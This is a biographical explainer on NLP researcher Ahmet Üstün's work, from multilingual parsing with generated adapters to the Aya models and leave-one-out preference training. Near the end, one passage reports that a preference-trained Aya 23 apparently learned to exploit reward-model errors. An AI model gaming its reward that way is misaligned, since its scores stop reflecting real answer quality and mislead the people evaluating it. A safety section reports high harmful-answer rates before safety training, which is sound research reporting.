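# Ahmet Üstün: a research career from multilingual language processing at Groningen to the Aya models at Cohere

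## Who is Ahmet Üstün, and what did he work on at Groningen?

Ahmet Üstün is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He earned his doctorate at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands and then joined the research arm of the AI company Cohere. There he was first author of the 2024 paper on Aya, a language model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Most of his work is about how a single model can serve many languages, including those with hardly any data, without getting worse at the languages it already handles well.

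Faroese is an example of a low-resource language, meaning one with little text or labelled data available for training models. Linguists have annotated thousands of Swedish sentences from which a program can learn to analyse grammar, but the Faroese collection that Üstün used has about 1,200, all reserved for testing. The usual remedy is to train a model on Swedish and other languages with more labelled data and hope that what it learns also helps with Faroese. This is called cross-lingual transfer. If the model sees no labelled Faroese before the test, the test is zero-shot.

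Adding languages to a model of fixed size lowers its quality in each one, because they all have to share a limited number of weights. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. In Üstün's experiments, a grammar analyser trained only on Korean scored 84.2 out of 100, while the same design trained on Korean and twelve other languages scored 78.0 on Korean. On his website as a doctoral student, Üstün gave his aim as finding "efficient multilingual adaptation methods for low-resource languages without suffering the curse of multilinguality".

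### From Turkish word structure to Groningen

According to a CV he posted around 2020, Üstün earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronic engineering at Middle East Technical University in Turkey in 2014, then a master's in cognitive science there in 2017, while working as a software engineer. His thesis, *Probabilistic Learning of Turkish Morphosemantics by Latent Syntax*, was about how a program might learn the meanings of the pieces that make up Turkish words. He also co-founded a small company, Comind AI, and won a Turkish state grant for a conversational platform to teach children foreign languages.

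A single Turkish word can express what takes several words in English. For example, *evlerimizde* means "in our houses", and its four parts mean house, plural, our and in. Most such forms appear rarely or never, even in a large body of text, so a program that treats each one as a separate item has few examples to learn from. This resembles the low-resource problem, but it arises within a single language. Üstün's first papers, most of them with Burcu Can of Hacettepe University, dealt with splitting words into these parts without labelled examples. One of them, *Characters or Morphemes: How to Represent Words?*, won the best paper award at a 2018 workshop on representation learning.

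He began the doctorate at Groningen in November 2018. The CV lists two supervisors, Gosse Bouma and Gertjan van Noord; his later website adds Arianna Bisazza and puts her first. The University of Groningen's *Completed Dissertations* list has him under 2023. He published a good deal outside the main line of the doctorate too. With Rob van der Goot, Barbara Plank and others he wrote MaChAmp, a toolkit for training one model on several language tasks, which won an outstanding paper award in 2021, and dblp's *Ahmet Üstün* page, an entry in a computer science bibliography, even has a paper on forecasting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. (Someone of the same name publishes in education research, so citation totals on aggregator sites may mix the two.)

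### UDapter: one parser, with weights made to order for each language

Üstün's main work at Groningen was UDapter, a dependency parser. It links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "the dog chased the cat", *dog* attaches to *chased* as its subject. The usual measure of a parser's accuracy is the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words that get both the right link and the right label. The data come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks (sets of sentences with their grammatical analysis) in many languages. The treebanks all use the same annotation scheme, which makes it possible to train a single parser on many languages.

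Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues (2020), in *UDapter*, started from multilingual BERT, a Google model that had learned from the text of the 104 largest Wikipedias. UDify, an earlier parser by Dan Kondratyuk and Milan Straka, also started there, but its training on treebanks changed all of the model's weights. UDapter keeps those weights frozen and puts adapters between them. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights inserted into a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. For an input $z$ it computes

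$$A(z) = W_{\text{up}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{down}}^{\top} z) + z$$

The adapter reduces $z$ to 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function (GELU), expands the result to the original size and adds it to the input. Each of the model's twelve layers has two adapters.

The difficulty is deciding who shares what. If all languages use the same adapters, Korean has no room to differ from Italian. If each language has its own, they share nothing through the adapters, and Faroese gets none at all, because there are no Faroese examples to train them on. In UDapter nobody trains adapter weights directly. A further network, the contextual parameter generator, produces them from a description of the language:

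$$\{\theta^{(\text{ad})}, \theta^{(\text{bf})}\} = (\mathbf{W}^{(\text{ad})}, \mathbf{W}^{(\text{bf})}) \cdot \mathbf{l}_e, \qquad \mathbf{l}_e = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{l}_t)$$

The calculation runs from right to left. The vector $\mathbf{l}_t$ holds 289 yes-or-no facts about a language: 103 about its syntax (such as word order), 28 about its phonology and 158 about its inventory of sounds. These facts, which linguists call typological features, come from URIEL, a database that covers more than 3,000 languages. A small two-layer network, the MLP, turns them into the language embedding $\mathbf{l}_e$, which has 32 numbers. Multiplying the embedding by the learned matrices $\mathbf{W}$ gives $\theta^{(\text{ad})}$, the adapter weights, and $\theta^{(\text{bf})}$, the weights of the top layer that scores every possible link between two words.

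$\mathbf{W}^{(\text{ad})}$ can be pictured as 32 complete sets of adapter weights. Each language gets its own blend of the 32, in proportions determined by its embedding. Training on treebanks adjusts the 32 sets and the small network that computes the proportions, so languages with similar features end up with similar adapters. The model can then produce adapter weights for Faroese from the language's features, without further training.

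Both techniques already existed. Neil Houlsby and colleagues had applied adapters to language models in 2019, and Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues had devised contextual parameter generation for translation in 2018. Typological features had a poor record in neural parsing. When Waleed Ammar and colleagues gave them to a parser in 2016, it did worse than with arbitrary language labels. The Groningen group's contribution was to combine the two techniques and use typological features to control the weights, instead of adding the features to each word as input.

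They trained on treebanks in 13 languages from a range of families: Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swedish and Turkish. The treebanks range from 3,700 sentences for Turkish to 15,000 for Russian. They ran the zero-shot test on 30 more languages, including Faroese, Welsh, Yoruba, Tagalog, ancient Akkadian and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia. Multilingual BERT's training data contained no text in 22 of the 30. For a fair comparison, the group retrained UDify on the same 13 treebanks, both as separate parsers and as a single shared one.

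| Parser | Average score, 13 training languages | Average score, 30 zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|
| UDify, a separate model for each language | 86.0 | – |
| UDify, one model for all 13 | 83.0 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary adapters, the same for every language | 85.0 | 32.9 |
| UDapter, embeddings learned without typology | 87.1 | 9.0 |
| UDapter | 87.3 | 36.5 |

A single UDify model shared among the 13 training languages scored three points lower than separate models for each language, an example of the curse of multilinguality. UDapter beat both versions of UDify in every language, by a statistically significant margin in all but English and Italian, and beat the best published scores in nine of the 13. Languages with small treebanks gained most over the shared model. Korean rose from 78.0 to 85.9 and Turkish from 62.9 to 69.6.

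UDapter is a bigger parser than UDify, with 550 million trainable parameters against 191 million. However, 13 separate UDify models add up to about 2.5 billion, and UDapter's count does not grow as languages are added. Extra capacity alone probably does not explain the gain. The ordinary adapters in the table were already four times as wide as UDapter's, and doubling their width again slightly improved results on the training languages but worsened them on the unseen ones.

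The zero-shot result is weaker. UDapter beats the shared UDify by 1.2 points on average, and Üstün and colleagues found a significant improvement in 16 of the 30 languages. More than a third of the average gain comes from two languages, Tagalog and Assyrian, whose test sets hold 55 and 57 sentences. UDapter's average score is only 36.5, so it gets nearly two words in three wrong. It scored 69.2 on Faroese, which might be of some use to a linguist, but only 8.1 on Bambara. A little real training data still helps a lot. The original UDify, which learned from every treebank then available, scored 83.4 on Telugu and 67.0 on Marathi, against UDapter's 71.1 and 44.4, presumably because those two languages have some training sentences.

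### What the ablations show about typology

An ablation removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. In the most striking one here (fourth row of the table), the group trained a UDapter without typological features, which learned an embedding for each of the 13 languages from scratch. It did almost as well as the full system on those languages (87.1 against 87.3). It had no embeddings for the unseen languages, so the group gave it the average of the 13 learned embeddings, and its score fell to 9.0.

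Typology adds about one point to zero-shot parsing when compared with a sensible alternative. The shared UDify, which has no information about languages, reached 35.3, against 36.5 with typology. The gap between 9.0 and 36.5 overstates the general benefit, because a parser whose weights depend on an embedding fails when the embedding is meaningless. Typology lets a parser with language-specific weights, and hence large gains on its training languages, work on unseen languages too. Ordinary adapters also helped the training languages, but they lost 2.4 points on the unseen ones.

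Using the embedding of a related language worked better than using the average, but worse than using typological features. The parser scored 64.1 on Faroese with Swedish's embedding, about five points below the full UDapter, and 69.9 on Belarusian with Russian's, compared with 79.3 for the full UDapter. The learned embeddings also suggest that typological features help. In the version with typology, Hebrew is near Arabic and the Indian languages form a cluster, while in the version without it, Korean is closer to English than to Japanese.

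It is unclear how much of this is typology in the strict sense, because URIEL has large gaps. Of the 289 features, 256 are missing for Faroese and all are missing for Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. URIEL's developers fill such gaps with guesses from the nearest languages, using a combined measure of family, geography and known features. The embedding for Upper Sorbian can therefore reflect only which languages are its relatives and neighbours.

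In the longer journal version of the paper, Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) examined this directly. When they took the guesses away and marked the missing values as unknown, the zero-shot average fell from 36.5 to 32.0 and Faroese from 69.2 to 61.6. They then trained the parser to fill the gaps itself, by hiding a fifth of the known features during training and adding the error in predicting them to the parsing error:

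$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{typo}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight given to the feature prediction. This method brought the average back to 35.0, and adding each language's geographical location raised it by about one more point. The parser could then work without outside guesses, but contrary to the group's expectations, it did not perform better than it had with them.

The journal version also tested UDapter on three tasks that label each word: part-of-speech tagging, morphological tagging (marking case, number, tense and so on) and named entity recognition (picking out the names of people, places and organisations). On the 13 training languages, UDapter beat the shared UDify on all three. Zero-shot, it was barely ahead in part-of-speech tagging (58.4 against 58.0), level in morphological tagging and behind in named entity recognition (65.6 against 67.4). Üstün and colleagues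 suggest that recognising names depends mostly on knowing words, which facts about syntax and sounds cannot supply, but they leave the question open. Their explanation seems plausible, and it would limit how much typology can help with tasks that depend on vocabulary.

### Denoising adapters and Hyper-X

Many languages have a fair amount of ordinary text but almost no parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) for training translation systems. From January to June 2021, Üstün worked on this problem as an intern at NAVER LABS Europe, the European research laboratory of the South Korean internet company Naver. This work led to *Multilingual Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Denoising Adapters* (2021), which he wrote with Alexandre Bérard, Laurent Besacier and Matthias Gallé.

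The standard technique at the time was back-translation. The model translates ordinary text in the new language into another, such as English, and then trains on its own output as if a translator had produced it. This takes a lot of computing and is hard to tune. Üstün and his co-authors took mBART-50, a model pretrained on text in 50 languages, and gave each language its own adapters. They trained these on ordinary text alone, by corrupting sentences and having the model restore them, which is the "denoising" of the title. Separately, they taught the model to translate using parallel text from other languages that had it. This ability carried over to a new language once its adapters were plugged in, so languages could be added one at a time without retraining the rest. The translations were about as good as those from back-translation on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a human translation.

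*Hyper-X* (2022), by Üstün, his three supervisors and Sebastian Ruder, returns to generated weights. UDapter handles one task at a time, so it has to be trained again for each new task. But a language may have sentences labelled for names and none labelled for parts of speech, while another language has the reverse. Hyper-X generates adapters from two embeddings, one for the language and one for the task, so a single network can learn from whatever combinations have data and then produce adapters for combinations it has never seen. When the training data mixed tasks and languages, it matched or beat the methods it was compared with, and it needed far fewer parameters and less training time than separate adapters.

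### Working with Bisazza

Bisazza is an associate professor at Groningen, where, according to InCLow's *Arianna Bisazza* profile, she founded the InCLow group and works on language modelling for low-resource languages. She had worked on the problem before UDapter. In 2019 she and Ke Tran published a study of zero-shot dependency parsing with pretrained multilingual models, and the UDapter papers cite it among the work they build on.

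The UDapter papers do not list each author's contribution. Üstün is first author of both and Bisazza second, followed by Bouma and van Noord, and the code is in Üstün's repository. First authors in this field have usually done most of the experiments and writing, so this suggests a student's project under close supervision. Dblp lists the same four authors in the same order for Hyper-X, followed by Ruder. Bisazza is not an author of the denoising adapters paper, which came out of the internship.

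*On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* (2021) reverses the roles, with Bisazza as first author, Üstün as second and Stephan Sportel as third. In languages such as Russian, Latin and Tamil, word endings mark who does what to whom, so the words can come in almost any order. Earlier studies had found such languages harder for parsers, and Bisazza and her co-authors asked whether they are also harder to translate. Real languages differ in too many ways to settle this, so the researchers built artificial ones in which they could vary word order and case marking separately. Free word order in the source language reduced translation quality very little overall, even though without case endings it can be impossible to tell subject from object when the sentence's meaning gives no clue. Adding case endings removed that ambiguity, but with small or medium amounts of training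 data, the fixed-order languages were still translated better.

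## What was his part in the first Aya model, and how was it built?

Üstün had probably joined Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm, by spring 2023, though the exact date is unclear. Dblp lists his first paper with Sara Hooker, who headed the lab, under May 2023. The lab also had an open science community through which independent researchers around the world could find collaborators.

Üstün and Hooker wrote three papers with various colleagues that year. The papers covered storing a model's weights in fewer bits, discarding poor text before pretraining, and instruction tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Hooker is the last author on all three, a position this field usually gives to the senior researcher.

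Aya grew out of the open science community. According to Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance*, it began in January 2023, when members wanted a joint project that would make language technology more useful in their own regions. The name is the Twi word for fern.

### The volunteers and their data

To teach a model to follow instructions, developers need examples of requests with good answers, and at the time most of these were in English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project gathered them in other languages. The team built a website where anyone fluent in a language could write a request and its answer, correct an existing pair, or rate other people's work. Contributors earned points and could see their place on a leaderboard. Nearly half of the users visited the site on a phone. At first, people could log in only through the chat service Discord,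 but the team added Google logins after finding that few people used Discord in some countries.

2,997 people in 119 countries registered, most of them under 35 and about two-thirds of them men. Asian languages received 59% of the contributions and African languages 27%, although 42 of the 101 languages on the original list were European and only 14 African. Some languages received too few contributions to be usable, while Wolof, which was not on the original list, received enough to be included.

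The resulting Aya dataset has 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote about 139,000 of them from scratch and corrected the rest. The project also released the Aya collection, which has 513 million examples in 114 languages. Nearly all the examples came from existing datasets, and the volunteers' pairs make up only about 0.04% of the collection. For 44 datasets, fluent speakers wrote templates, which are fixed wordings that turn an entry into a request and an answer. For example, a template might turn a film review labelled "positive" into a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. The team also machine-translated 19 English datasets into 101 languages.

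### Did Üstün lead Aya?

Üstün probably led the work on the model, but "led Aya" gives him too much credit. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) has 17 authors, five of whom share first authorship: Üstün, Viraat Aryabumi, Zheng-Xin Yong, Wei-Yin Ko and Daniel D'souza. Üstün is listed first, and the order is not alphabetical. He and Hooker are also the two corresponding authors. The main text does not specify who did what, so we cannot separate his share of the design, experiments and writing from that of the other four first authors.

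Other people led the data collection, which ran in parallel. Shivalika Singh is first author of the dataset paper, and the corresponding authors are Singh, Marzieh Fadaee and Hooker. Üstün is 31st of 33 authors, in a group of four lab researchers at the end of the list, which suggests he had an advisory role. Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer are also in that group, and both are near the end of the model paper's author list too. Fadaee joined Hooker's team as a senior research scientist in January 2023. Kreutzer, who had worked at Google Translate, now has the same title, according to Mila's *Julia Kreutzer* profile.

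Cohere For AI says it led the Aya initiative, but names no individual leader. It lists Üstün in a core team of about 40 people, in alphabetical order. NAVER LABS Europe, where he had been an intern, comes closest to saying he led Aya. Its announcement of a talk he gave there, *Aya* (2024), introduces him as "one of the leading members" of the initiative. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, but this one fits the author lists. If one person led the whole project, it was more likely Hooker, who ran the lab and is last author and a corresponding author of both papers.

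### Instruction tuning and the choice of base model

A newly pretrained language model has learned to predict text, and it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of requests and good answers, so that the model learns to do what the request asks. For each pair, training adjusts the weights to make the good answer more probable. The Aya group's description of the quantity to minimise amounts to

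$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}-\log p(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is its answer and $N$ is the number of pairs. The answer has $|y_i|$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The inner sum is large when the model gives a low probability to the right next token, given the request and the answer so far. Dividing by the answer's length makes a one-word answer count as much as a long story, so long answers don't dominate the training.

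The first Aya model, now known as Aya 101, started from the largest version of mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text in 101 languages. Üstün and his co-authors knew that mT5 was dated. Stronger open models existed, such as Meta's Llama, but they were trained mainly on English, and instruction tuning does not easily teach a model a language missing from its original training data. Aya 101 therefore covers the same languages as mT5. Wolof is not one of them, so the Wolof examples that volunteers had written were no use for training it. The group also considered BLOOM, which covers fewer languages, and tried umT5, a newer relative of mT5, which did no better in early experiments.

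The group built Aya 101 by training mT5's own weights. Unlike Üstün's Groningen models, it has no adapters and no weights generated from facts about a language. The group relied on the model's size and a better balance of data to limit the curse of multilinguality.

### The data, and why most of it was translated

The group assembled 203 million examples but trained on only 25 million, counting repeats, over 30,000 steps. So they had to decide how often to draw from each source. The last column of the table gives the proportions for the final model.

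| Source | Languages | Examples | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| xP3x: existing datasets turned into requests with templates | 101 | 168 million | 15% |
| Data Provenance Collection: public datasets whose licences allow commercial use | 14 | 1.65 million | 3.5% |
| Aya collection, templates | 61 | 18.9 million | 1.5% |
| Aya dataset, written or corrected by volunteers | 64 | 199,500 | 10% |
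| Aya collection, machine translations | 93 | 7.5 million | 47.5% |
| ShareGPT-Command: answers from a Cohere model, machine-translated | 93 | 6.8 million | 22.5% |

Translated text made up about 7% of the available examples but 70% of the training mix. The xP3x data made up more than 80% of the examples but only 15% of the mix, because much of it is repetitive and its answers tend to be short. Before the group used this data, at least two people inspected every template. The group discarded half of the English templates and over a third of the others, which removed nearly a fifth of the examples.

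For ShareGPT-Command, the group took about 62,000 English requests that people had typed into ChatGPT and shared online. They discarded ChatGPT's answers, since OpenAI's terms forbid training on them, and used Cohere's model, Command, to generate new ones. Cohere's terms contain the same ban, but the company made an exception for the project.

Machine translation introduces errors and stilted phrasing, known as translationese, and text translated from English lacks the cultural references of text originally written in the language. However, nobody had enough original examples for most of the 101 languages, and commissioning them would have been very expensive. Translation also let the group choose English datasets with long, varied answers, which were scarce elsewhere. To limit repetition, they drew a different random sample of up to 3,000 examples from each dataset for each language. They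 made an exception for Dolly, a set of 15,000 varied examples written by Databricks employees, and translated all of it.

They tested the choice by training two more models with different proportions. One drew more on templates and did slightly better on multiple-choice tasks (75.1% against 73.9%). The translation-heavy model was better at translating into English, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred its free-form answers in 47% of comparisons, against 31% for the template-heavy one. They chose the translation-heavy model because they cared most about free-form answers.

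The other model drew a quarter of its training from the volunteers' dataset, and generally did worst. Üstün and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size, not its quality. At that proportion, the model went through each example more than 30 times, enough to start memorising. Even the final model went through each one about 12 times. Their explanation seems fair, because the human-written examples improved free-form answers in a separate experiment that added the sources one after another.

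### How Aya 101 scored in 2024

The results below date from early 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed them. The group compared Aya mainly with mT0 and BLOOMZ, two open models that an earlier project had instruction-tuned on 46 languages. mT0 has the same base model as Aya, while BLOOMZ is more than 13 times as large. The group also trained mT0x from the same base on all 101 languages, using the xP3x data without pruning or rebalancing. The comparison with mT0x is the most informative because it and Aya differ mainly in their instruction data.

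| Model | Parameters | Languages | Unseen tasks (% correct) | Exam questions (% correct) | Translation into English | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 | 13 billion | 46 | 72.9 | 31.5 | – | – |
| BLOOMZ | 176 billion | 46 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| mT0x | 13 billion | 101 | 65.8 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| Aya 101 | 13 billion | 101 | 73.9 | 37.3 | 29.1 | 19.0 |

The unseen tasks are of kinds the group kept out of the training data, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or picking the right ending for a story. Extending mT0's recipe to 101 languages lowered the score by seven points. Aya covers the same 101 languages with a model of the same size and scores one point above mT0, so most of the loss came from poor data for the added languages, not from the curse of multilinguality. Size still matters a great deal, since a version of Aya with 1.2 billion parameters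 got only 45.9% on these tasks. Üstün and his co-authors suspected that even 13 billion was far too few for so many languages.

The exam questions come from a machine-translated version of MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Aya scored 37.3%, clearly ahead of weak competitors.

The translation scores use a variant of BLEU. Aya was trained on translation, though not on the test sentences. The group left mT0 and BLOOMZ out of this comparison because those models' training data included sentences from the test collection. Aya's relative improvement over mT0x was largest for languages with few resources, at 47%, compared with 36% for those with many. Its lead in summarising news and answering questions about a text was small, around 2%.

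The translation test covered 93 languages, but each of the unseen tasks covered only six to 15, mostly languages with plenty of data. So there is good evidence that Aya could translate many smaller languages better than mT0x, but much less evidence about whether it could reason or hold a useful conversation in them.

Paid annotators in seven languages compared free-form responses to 200 requests. They preferred Aya's answer to mT0x's in 77% of cases, preferred mT0x's in 8%, and called the rest ties. Aya also won 77% of comparisons with mT0, which the annotators judged in five of the languages. The group used GPT-4 as a cheaper judge for up to ten languages, and Aya won 87% of those comparisons against mT0 and 86% against mT0x. GPT-4's judgments matched the human annotators' 70 to 77% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

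These wins are less impressive than they look. Aya's answers averaged 310 characters and mT0's 49, and the group acknowledges that GPT-4 may have favored longer answers. Annotators found repetition, off-topic text and factual errors in Aya's answers, as well as grammatical mistakes, particularly in Russian and Serbian. They often preferred Aya because it at least tried to answer the request. The test did not include BLOOMZ or any commercial chatbot. In a separate comparison with Bactrian-X, a model built on Llama, GPT-4 preferred Aya in four languages but Bactrian-X in English.

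### Safety training

Aya 101 had no protection against misuse at first. The group gave it 120 harmful requests per language from AdvBench, a standard test set, and human judges rated 89 to 90% of its answers harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave lower rates for some other languages, down to 65% for Zulu. The Zulu rate was lower because Aya was less able to give a correct and usable answer, not because it was safer by design.

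The model refused 88% of the time when each request came after a short instruction to check for harmful intent and decline if it found any. Many refusals described the model as trained by Cohere, so it had apparently picked up the behaviour from Command's answers in the training data. But such an instruction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and in early experiments it made some answers about racial and gender groups more toxic.

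The group therefore used a method called safety context distillation, which other researchers had developed for English. It had three steps:

1. An early version of Aya, with the warning text in front, answered 1,360 harmful requests in each language.
2. The group paired its refusals with the original requests, without the warning text.
3. They made these pairs 3% of the training mixture and trained a new model, Aya Safe, which learned to refuse without a warning.

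Human judges rated 4 to 11% of Aya Safe's answers harmful, with the highest rate in Hindi. It was even safer than the early model that had supplied the refusals. Aya Safe scored 0.2 to 3.2 points lower than the original model on the ordinary tests. On harmless requests, human judges preferred the original 36% of the time and Aya Safe 28%, and saw no difference in the remaining 36%. The researchers looked for needless refusals in English and Turkish and found only one.

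This is strong evidence for a narrow claim, because the test requests were of the same kind as the training requests and the group did not try skilled attacks. They had also translated the requests from English, so the training reflects an English-speaking idea of what is harmful. The training hardly reduced the toxic language that Aya sometimes produced in reply to innocent prompts. Aya was generally less toxic than mT0x, but in English it wrote more toxic text about some groups, including Asian people.

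### Limits and recognition

Üstün and his co-authors acknowledge that the model's old base left it with little information about recent events and made it weaker than newer English-centred models. They also say that it was too big for most home computers and probably too small for its 101 languages, and that quality varied widely among those languages. The *Aya 23 technical report*, on the successor model, names the lack of strong multilingual base models as one of two main obstacles in the field.

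Most of the volunteers for a language often came from a single region, so their examples did not necessarily represent everyone who speaks it. The group warns, for example, that the French data might contain a lot about the food and history of France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. The model also learned little about dialects or how people switch between languages in conversation. In languages such as Yoruba and Japanese, where the right wording depends on the other person's status, it could easily use the wrong tone.

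Üstün and colleagues' *Aya Model* won a best paper award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. The ACL's archive lists it as a winner, and Cohere For AI congratulated the authors and the project's collaborators worldwide in its *C4AI Newsletter September 2024* (2024).

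## What has he worked on since, and what is his role now?

The group that built Aya 101 suspected that its 13 billion parameters were far too few for 101 languages. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, both from 2024, each cover only 23 languages, which about half the world's population speaks. Tiny Aya followed in early 2026 and covers about 70 languages with a quarter of Aya 101's parameters. Üstün is no longer the first author. Viraat Aryabumi is the first author of Aya 23, and Alejandro Salamanca and Diana Abagyan share first authorship of Tiny Aya.

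Covering fewer languages seemed to work. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the smaller version of Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Aya 101. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the smaller Aya 23 also won 62 to 69% of comparisons with models of similar size from Google, Meta and Mistral, though those companies did not claim that their models supported many languages. Dropping 78 languages may not be what helped, because Aya 101 started from the dated mT5 and Aya 23 from a newer model.

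### A simpler way to do preference training

Instruction tuning gives a model good answers to imitate, but no information about which of two passable answers is better. Preference training supplies that. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is

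$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$. The fraction compares the probability the model now gives that answer with the probability it gave before preference training. The second term penalises drifting from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model's text becomes less coherent as training pushes the score higher.

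The standard algorithm in early 2024 was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It typically keeps four models in memory: the one being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. It also clips large updates to keep training stable.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that language models don't need most of PPO's components. PPO's safeguards suit a learner that starts out acting at random, when one bad update can ruin it. A model that has been through pretraining and instruction tuning already gives nearly all the probability to a few sensible next tokens. It also receives a reward only for a complete answer, so there is little benefit in estimating the value of partial ones. They tested this by changing or removing parts of PPO. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time,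 and training went no worse without it. Training reached a lower reward the more it relied on the critic's predictions instead of the actual reward.

They recommended a method that Wouter Kool and colleagues had devised in 2019, called REINFORCE leave-one-out. The model writes $k$ answers to the same request, and the method compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

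$\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make answer $y_i$ more likely. The bracket, called the advantage, determines how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. If four answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0, the best answer has an advantage of about 0.67, because the other three average 0.33. The rest have advantages of about 0.13, −0.13 and −0.67. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. Without subtracting the average, it would also make the third answer more likely, because its reward is positive. Leaving an answer's own reward out of the average keeps the estimate unbiased, and the method needs no critic.

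The group compared methods on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue, using two base models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each method's output over the reference text in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
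| RAFT, which trains only on the best of four answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| DPO, which learns from fixed pairs without a reward model | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Leave-one-out with four answers beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The biggest gap seems to come partly from a PPO run that went wrong. In that test, PPO's answers averaged about 16 tokens and leave-one-out's about 61, and GPT-4, which judged them, may favour longer answers. Leave-one-out led DPO and RAFT by two points or less in the same test. Ahmadian and his co-authors used no human judges. Their results are good evidence that the simpler method is sufficient, but weaker evidence about how PPO performs when it is well tuned.

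Arash Ahmadian is the paper's first author, and Üstün is seventh of eight, just before Sara Hooker. Seventh of eight usually indicates an advisory role, though Üstün is also one of four authors whose email addresses appear on the paper. The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the paper in its references as appearing at the 2024 ACL conference.

### Does preference training help languages it leaves out?

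John Dang and colleagues applied the method to the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which had only been instruction-tuned. Üstün is the fifth of six authors and one of three corresponding authors, with Dang and Hooker.

Preference data hardly existed in most languages, so Üstün and his colleagues made their own. They machine-translated about 50,000 English requests into Aya 23's other 22 languages. For each request, they collected an English answer from Command, an older Cohere model, and translated it, then had the newer Command R+ answer directly in the target language. A reward model rated the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Aya 101 had been trained mostly on translated text, but here the translations were used mainly as examples of answers to avoid.

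The group then trained Aya 23 on preference data from some languages, tested it on the others, and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the new model's answers with those of the original. After leave-one-out training on English alone, the new model won 46% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39%. When the group spread the same number of examples over English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, the model won 55% and lost 36% in the remaining 18 languages. With DPO instead of leave-one-out training, wins exceeded losses by only two percentage points after training on English and four after training on the five languages.

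Using all 23 languages didn't improve open-ended answers further, but it did help with summaries. Including other languages also seemed to help English, whose win rate rose from 47.5% to 53.0% when English made up only about 2,000 of the 50,000 examples. But the English test had just 200 requests, so the difference could be chance.

These results show cross-lingual transfer of a limited kind. Aya 23 had already learned all 23 languages in pretraining and instruction tuning, and only the preference training left some out, so we can't infer that preference training in German would help with a language the model barely knows. When the group increased the data to 230,000 examples, the leave-one-out model got much worse after half a pass through them. They suspect it had learned to exploit reward-model errors, which may be more common in some languages than in others.

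### Tiny Aya: back to 70 languages

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3.35 billion parameters that can run on a phone without an internet connection. Its languages include Khmer, Yoruba and Zulu, as well as Wolof, which Aya 101 did not cover.

The group tried to balance the languages from the start, beginning with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer that has seen little Khmer cuts it into many small fragments, so the model has to process more pieces for the same sentence. To prevent this, the group set each language's share of the tokenizer's training text as

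$$w_i = \frac{w_i^{d}\, w_i^{b}}{\sum_n w_n^{d}\, w_n^{b}}$$

The factor $w_i^{d}$ reflects how much data language $i$ has. The factor $w_i^{b}$ depends on the group of languages that share language $i$'s family and script, and is meant to keep the largest languages from crowding out the rest. The same grouping guided the balance of the pretraining data, and the model trained on six trillion tokens of it.

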